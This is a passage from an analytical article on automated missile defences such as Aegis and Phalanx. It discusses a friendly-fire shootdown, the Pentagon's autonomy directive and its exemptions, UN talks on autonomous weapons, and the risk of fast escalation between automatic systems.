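On these assumptions the rule would have spared both jets, because it tests an object's movement as well as its apparent identity. The identity checks would have failed in the computer as they did in the control room. A computer gives less weight to a missing reply when the equipment is faulty only if somebody writes that into the rule.

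The result depends heavily on the assumed speed and height. The second jet used its afterburners to escape, and a jet that speeds up may meet a condition it failed a few seconds earlier. A jet flying lower and faster than assumed could have met every condition of the rule, like the jet with the broken transponder in the earlier example.

A looser rule would also have been dangerous. Eyer says that while the group was under attack, the ships' task was to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". A computer following that instruction literally would have fired at both jets, and perhaps at the third aircraft. The captain seems to have applied a similar rule. How narrow the rule was probably mattered more than whether a person or a computer applied it.

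The crew could have added a rule to hold fire along the path that jets follow to the carrier. But an enemy missile aimed at the carrier may fly along the same path, particularly if it comes from the same direction as the returning jets. A safer rule would hold fire only on tracks that stay at landing speed and height, and the group would have to tell the cruiser's crew each time the carrier turned.

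The Gettysburg already had one automatic safeguard, according to Eyer. Before each missile shot, the system sends a Mode 5 query and blocks the shot if it receives a friendly reply. He says this failed because the software did not pass on the reply. The query is a useful last check, but it is not independent, since it relies on the IFF equipment whose failure may have caused the mistake.

### Repairs and blame

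The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, too little forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The summary is incomplete because it omits the faults in Aegis. At a briefing on the day of its release, senior officers said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting them.

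Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on what the ship's technology showed them. This criticism is fair for the IFF and Link 16 failures, which sailors had seen repeatedly and which should have made them doubt a missing reply. If Eyer is right, it is less fair for software faults that nobody had told them about.

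Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to judge the total risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of practice. Officers also described 15 new training initiatives. More training would have helped people on the cruiser understand the plan and speak up, but it could not have restored the missing IFF replies.

Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a normal two-year tour. Both may be right, because the Navy also uses "relieved" for an ordinary handover. Navy officials said they had taken action against people involved but refused to say what action. Eyer had warned that the Navy tends to blame a single captain and leave wider problems alone. Here it did spend money on the wider problems, but the blacked-out report makes it hard to judge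 whether it has fixed them.

### Attacks on American ships in 2026

The war with Iran brought attacks from a better-armed opponent. On 7 May 2026 Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at the destroyers USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason in the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command said that its forces intercepted the attacks and that nothing hit the ships (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed "significant damage" (Asianet Newsable, *US confirms Iranian missile, drone attacks on naval vessels in Hormuz*).

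The destroyers faced the kind of mixed attack in combat that Pentagon testers had been unable to stage. Central Command did not say how many weapons Iran launched or how the ships divided the work between people and computers, so the outcome is weaker evidence about Aegis than a well-measured test would have been.

Iran and the United States continued to give conflicting accounts of attacks on American ships. In June, Iranian state media said missiles and drones had targeted American ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and the US military replied that no warship had been struck (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*). In September, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit two destroyers with ballistic missiles (Naval Today, 2026, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*), which Central Command denied (Naval Today, 2026, *US denies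 Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers*).

The American denials are more believable than the Iranian claims, because a serious hit on a destroyer would be hard to hide from sailors' families and anyone who saw the ship in port. But a ship can escape damage because its defences worked, decoys drew the missile away or the missile would have missed anyway. Central Command does not distinguish between these cases in its statements.

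The attacks were still continuing in early December, when a US official said that American forces were intercepting about a dozen Iranian missiles or drones a day, according to a Radio Free Europe report relayed in Infokava's *US F-16 goes down near the Strait of Hormuz*. Many of them were probably aimed at merchant ships, but the official did not say how many of the interceptions were made by warships.

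An American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December 2026. Central Command said it had rescued the pilot, who ejected near the coast of Oman, and was investigating the cause, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. The New York Times reported the next day that investigators were examining whether friendly fire had brought the jet down. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the suspected source was another American fighter, not a ship.

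## Weapons rules and the dispute over what these defences prove

American crews who set Aegis or Phalanx to fire automatically do so under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Missile defences come up in both debates because they are the main example of machines that have chosen targets and fired on them for decades.

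### How the directive sorts weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is.

- **Semi-autonomous:** the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still do the tracking, timing and homing by itself.
- **Autonomous:** the weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
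- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator step in and stop it.

A Phalanx works as a semi-autonomous weapon in manual mode, with a human in the loop, and as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less obvious when an officer makes one decision about a whole raid. The directive counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific group, but it does not count a general class of targets as one. An officer who sees ten missiles on the screen and approves fire at all of them has therefore selected a specific group, and the ship is still a semi-autonomous weapon. If the captain instead activates an Aegis rule against anything low, fast and approaching, the approval covers only a class of targets, and the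 same ship becomes an autonomous weapon.

Other official writing uses the words differently. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones, and says the former are not yet in widespread development. Under the directive's definition, the US Navy has had autonomous weapons since 1980. People who cite Phalanx as a precedent and people who call autonomous weapons a future technology may be using different definitions. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, suggests specifying which functions are autonomous and within what limits, which would avoid much of this confusion.

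The directive requires designers of every weapon it covers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. That fits the way Aegis crews write their rules in advance. American allies use similarly flexible phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

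### The exemption for ships and bases

Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before it enters service. They review, among other things, whether it will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and whether realistic tests are planned or complete. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

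The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised systems from this review if they engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. They must be protecting a base, ship, aircraft or vehicle with people in it. This describes Phalanx and C-RAM almost exactly. Each condition rules out a different kind of weapon but leaves a gap.

| Condition | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
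|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises | A weapon that nobody can stop | The operator has only seconds to notice a mistake |
| Local defence | A weapon that goes looking for targets | The directive does not define "local", and some defences reach beyond 100 km |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Automatic fire when there is time for a decision | The crew wrongly believes it is under attack |
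| Equipment as the target | A weapon that picks out people | The equipment is an aircraft with people inside |
| People on the ship or base | A defence left to run alone | The crew is present but not watching |

Patriot's attack on the British Tornado in 2003 would probably have met all five conditions, at least as the Patriot crew understood the situation. The conditions concern how the military intends to use a weapon, so they cannot prevent a mistake about what the target is.

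Other parts of the directive address such mistakes more directly, and they apply to exempt weapons too. The military must test all these weapons realistically, review their legality and train their operators. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The tactical director near Karbala needed to know this before ordering the launchers to ready status.

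The U.S. Department of Defense widened the exemption in 2023. The 2012 version covered weapons defending manned bases and weapons on board manned platforms, but excluded human targets. The new version also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects.

The Pentagon also added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These weapons still need a supervisor and may engage only equipment, but their use is not limited to local defence or to time-critical or saturation attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since an uncrewed boat may need to stop a missile as quickly as a frigate does. But the boat's supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

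The 2012 version dealt with part of that problem by requiring designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start choosing its own targets if it lost communications. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement. But a weapon designed to choose its own targets in that situation would count as autonomous, so it would need a senior review unless another exemption covered it.

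Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the basic definition had hardly changed. The Pentagon had removed the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person. The group's larger objection, made with the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic, is that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop when it should restrain them. The new exemption supports that criticism. The two-stage review counts against it, but outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had been reviewed, the Pentagon refused to discuss any particular system.

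Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon must also tell Congress when it changes the directive or waives a review, but these rules don't require it to inform the public.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to produce it and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. No replacement appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the exemption for ships and bases will change.

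CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written in response to the order, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, and that they should also count the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. The paper does not discuss Aegis, but Aegis supports its argument. In automatic mode, the ship's computers choose the missile's target, so officials who examined only the missile would miss the part of the system that makes the decision.

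The paper also argues that the United States should experiment with autonomy soon, because Russia is already doing so in Ukraine. Its evidence for Russia's lead is mixed, since it says nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish but later describes Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems.

The American military may already be extending the argument from speed beyond defence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the military's targeting procedures. The revision foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The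 second claim is false if "AI" includes the older software in Phalanx and Aegis, but the official probably meant newer systems.

The Pentagon's supervision of those newer systems has weaknesses. GAO, the congressional auditors who had found many Phalanx guns out of order, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it entered service. The office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring in service is important, because the Navy discovered some of the Gettysburg's faults only after the ship had shot down a friendly jet.

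### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations but could not get consensus. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the procedure, and that delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on the last night.

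States agreed to have a group of government experts draw up an "instrument" within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote shows wide support for some kind of rules, but it cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

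Few of the proposals for a treaty would ban ship defences, so these are not the main obstacle to one. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target, on the area and duration of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off in time. A Phalanx on a warship in the open sea could meet all of these conditions, but an automatic gun next to a busy airport might not.

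China would ban fewer weapons. Its papers for the talks in 2018 and 2022 describe unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, operate with no human control at any stage and cannot be stopped once they start. That description excludes Phalanx, which its crew can stop, and almost any other weapon that can be switched off. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automatic functions can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

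Human Rights Watch has been more suspicious of the defences themselves since at least the time of the directive. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* treated Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons, and questioned how much an operator can contribute with only seconds to override the computer.

### The argument from precedent

Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, and others think decades of use show that armed forces can keep automatic fire within limits and within the law. Crews switch these systems on against particular threats, and commanders are accountable for their use. On this view, governments should judge a new autonomous weapon by how well people can limit its use.

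Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts drew almost the opposite lesson in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of air-defence systems. They examined how militaries had added automatic functions over the decades and looked closely at several disasters, including Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They argued that meaningful control requires operators to understand how a system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question its output. In practice, operators often lacked one or more of these abilities.

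Bode and Watts argued more broadly that decades of designing these systems, training crews for them and deploying them had made a minor role for the operator seem normal and appropriate. No government ever formally decided that a few seconds with an override button was enough human control. If they are right, new weapons will be judged against this low standard.

Both sides can cite the same features of these defences, starting with their narrow range of targets. Few things fly 5 metres above the sea at 300 metres per second, so a rule against sea-skimming missiles rarely applies to anything harmless. But whether a rule is narrow also depends on what else is in the air. The US Army's description of an anti-radiation missile also fit a descending Tornado jet. An Aegis rule that fits only missiles when the ocean is empty may also fit friendly jets when a carrier is nearby.

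Phalanx can hit targets within a circle of about 7 square kilometres, while a defence that reaches 100 kilometres covers about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly 4,500 times as much. Evidence that a ship can safely let Phalanx fire automatically is therefore only weak evidence that it can safely do the same with a long-range missile.

Crews also differ in how long they leave a system on automatic. The Aegis crew at Dahlgren unlocked the weapons for a single engagement, while Patriot batteries in Iraq stayed in automatic mode between attacks. Supporters of automatic defence can fairly cite the Dahlgren crew, but crews under threat for weeks may be tempted to leave their systems on automatic for longer, as those in Iraq did.

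Bode and Watts's best evidence concerns the ability to switch the system off. Hawley found that human control of Patriot often meant little more than having somebody at the console. The Gettysburg's near miss with the second jet is better evidence for Work's side, since somebody apparently disabled the missile in flight, although the crew of the first jet had to eject.

Neither side's evidence comes from a fair sample. Bode and Watts concentrated on well-known disasters, which cannot show how often operators lacked real control when nothing went wrong. In some of their cases, including Iran Air 655, the weapon did not fire automatically but because a person decided to fire. Supporters often count years without an accident, but Aegis's automatic firing rules were switched off for most of those years.

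The claim about what has become normal is harder to test. The directive gives it some support, because the Pentagon wrote existing practice into the 2012 exemption and then widened the exemption in 2023. In his 2023 commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre notes that he led the working group that drafted the first version. The group had to write rules for a military that already depended on Phalanx and Aegis. But failures have also pushed armed forces towards more human control. After the shootdowns of 2003, the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, and the Army began teaching crews to doubt the computer. If practice creates standards, as Bode and Watts argue, public failures can raise those standards as well as lower them.

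The strongest reason to treat missile defence as a special case is that each shot requires little legal judgement. An incoming anti-ship missile is always a lawful target, has nobody on board, and will probably kill people if it arrives. The defenders mainly have to be sure that it is a missile. Someone attacking a truck on a road also has to decide whether the truck is military, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the expected harm to them would be excessive, and the answers may change within a minute. Decades of experience with Phalanx and Aegis provide evidence about recognising missiles, but hardly any about these other judgements.

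### Flash war

Scharre's main worry in *Army of None* is a "flash war", in which automatic systems on two sides react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. His model is the "flash crash" in the American stock market.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 percent from its previous close, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the sudden drop. According to a later report by American regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts tied to the value of shares. The program set its selling speed according to the recent volume of trading, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading in them for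 five seconds.

Each program followed its instructions, and the damage came from how they interacted. Scharre thinks the danger is greater between armed forces, because they hide their software from each other and cannot test how the two sides' systems will behave together. No outside body can pause a war the way an exchange can pause trading. Regulators also cancelled thousands of the trades made at absurd prices that day, but nobody can reverse a missile strike.

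Suppose that each shot in such a loop provokes m shots in return, so that one original shot leads to mⁿ shots in round n. If m is 1.5, the tenth round has about 58 shots. If m is 0.8, the exchange dies out. Ten rounds take five minutes at 30 seconds each, or ten hours if leaders spend an hour considering each reply. Automation makes the rounds faster, but the fighting grows only if m is above 1. People help mainly because the slower pace gives them time to lower m.

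For a pure missile defence, m is zero. Phalanx shoots at the missile, not at whoever launched it, so two ships armed only with such guns could sit side by side indefinitely without starting a fight. But the other side has a reason to shoot back if a ship's rules also let it fire automatically at an aircraft or ship that is about to launch, or if the defence mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile.

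In Iraq in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar mistakenly locked on to the jet. The incident resembled the first step of a flash war, but it ended there, partly because both were on the same side. If they had belonged to rival countries in a tense crisis, each side's commanders might have believed that the other had attacked first.

Physical weapons also slow the process in ways that have no equivalent in a market. Missiles take minutes to fly a long distance, and ships run out of them. Ten rounds in five minutes would be possible only at short range. The comparison with stock trading fits attacks on computer networks much better than naval combat.

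### The RAND wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored the same danger in a wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players represented countries in a future crisis in East Asia, with the United States and Japan opposing China. Their forces included many uncrewed and AI-controlled systems, and they could choose how much to let these act without human approval.

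The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' settings to signal resolve. A captain in the Red Sea would choose a setting based on the threat and the friendly aircraft nearby, but a government trying to impress an opponent may switch on automatic fire just when a mistake would do the most harm. The signal may also fail, because a ship set to fire automatically looks the same from outside as one waiting for approval.

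The game is useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but it gives very little evidence of how likely they are. RAND's designers had to imagine how future weapons would behave, and their assumptions affect how fast the weapons escalate. A single game also has no control group, and players with ordinary crewed forces might have escalated too, only more slowly. And the players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder than real leaders.

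### Weapons that attack, roam or face each other

The case for automatic fire is weaker when a weapon is used to attack. A ship's crew cannot choose when a missile comes over the horizon, and may have only 32 seconds to respond. An attacker can usually choose when to strike and take longer to check the target. Sometimes an attacker also has little time, as when a mobile launcher is about to drive away, but losing one chance to hit a launcher is seldom as serious as letting a missile hit a ship with 300 people on board.

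A weapon that roams also passes far more objects it could mistake for a target. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second for two hours and can examine everything within a kilometre on either side. It would search 720 square kilometres, about 100 times the area within Phalanx's effective range. If there is one harmless object resembling a target for every 100 square kilometres, the drone would pass about seven of them. At the same density, Phalanx would have an average of 0.07 such objects within range at any moment.

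Israel's Harpy is an existing example of such a weapon. It circles over an area, searches for the signals of enemy radars and dives on one when it finds it. It attacks only a narrow range of targets, perhaps narrower than Patriot's in 2003. This is one of the features that make ship defences easier to control, but the Harpy lacks the others, since it covers a large area and has no crew beside it.

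Supervision also becomes harder with distance. CSIS points out that most drones depend on a continuous link to their operators, and that jamming, hills or the curve of the Earth can break it. Armies want more autonomy largely so that weapons can keep working when the link fails, but their supervisors can then no longer stop them. On a ship, by contrast, a sailor can usually reach the gun's controls even if the radios fail.

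Aegis crews can test their rules against local traffic, but not against an automatic opponent's software, which the enemy keeps secret and may change overnight. When automatic systems fight each other in a war already under way, as in Ukraine, the main result may be that one beats the other. Automatic guns there can fire at self-steering drones without making the war noticeably larger. The risk of escalation is greater when two navies are watching each other at close range and neither has yet decided to fight.

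In a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that countries negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, or let a country mark areas where its systems will defend themselves automatically. The 1972 promise was fairly easy to check because a captain can see where another ship's gun is pointing, but a promise about what the other ship's software will do would be much harder to check.
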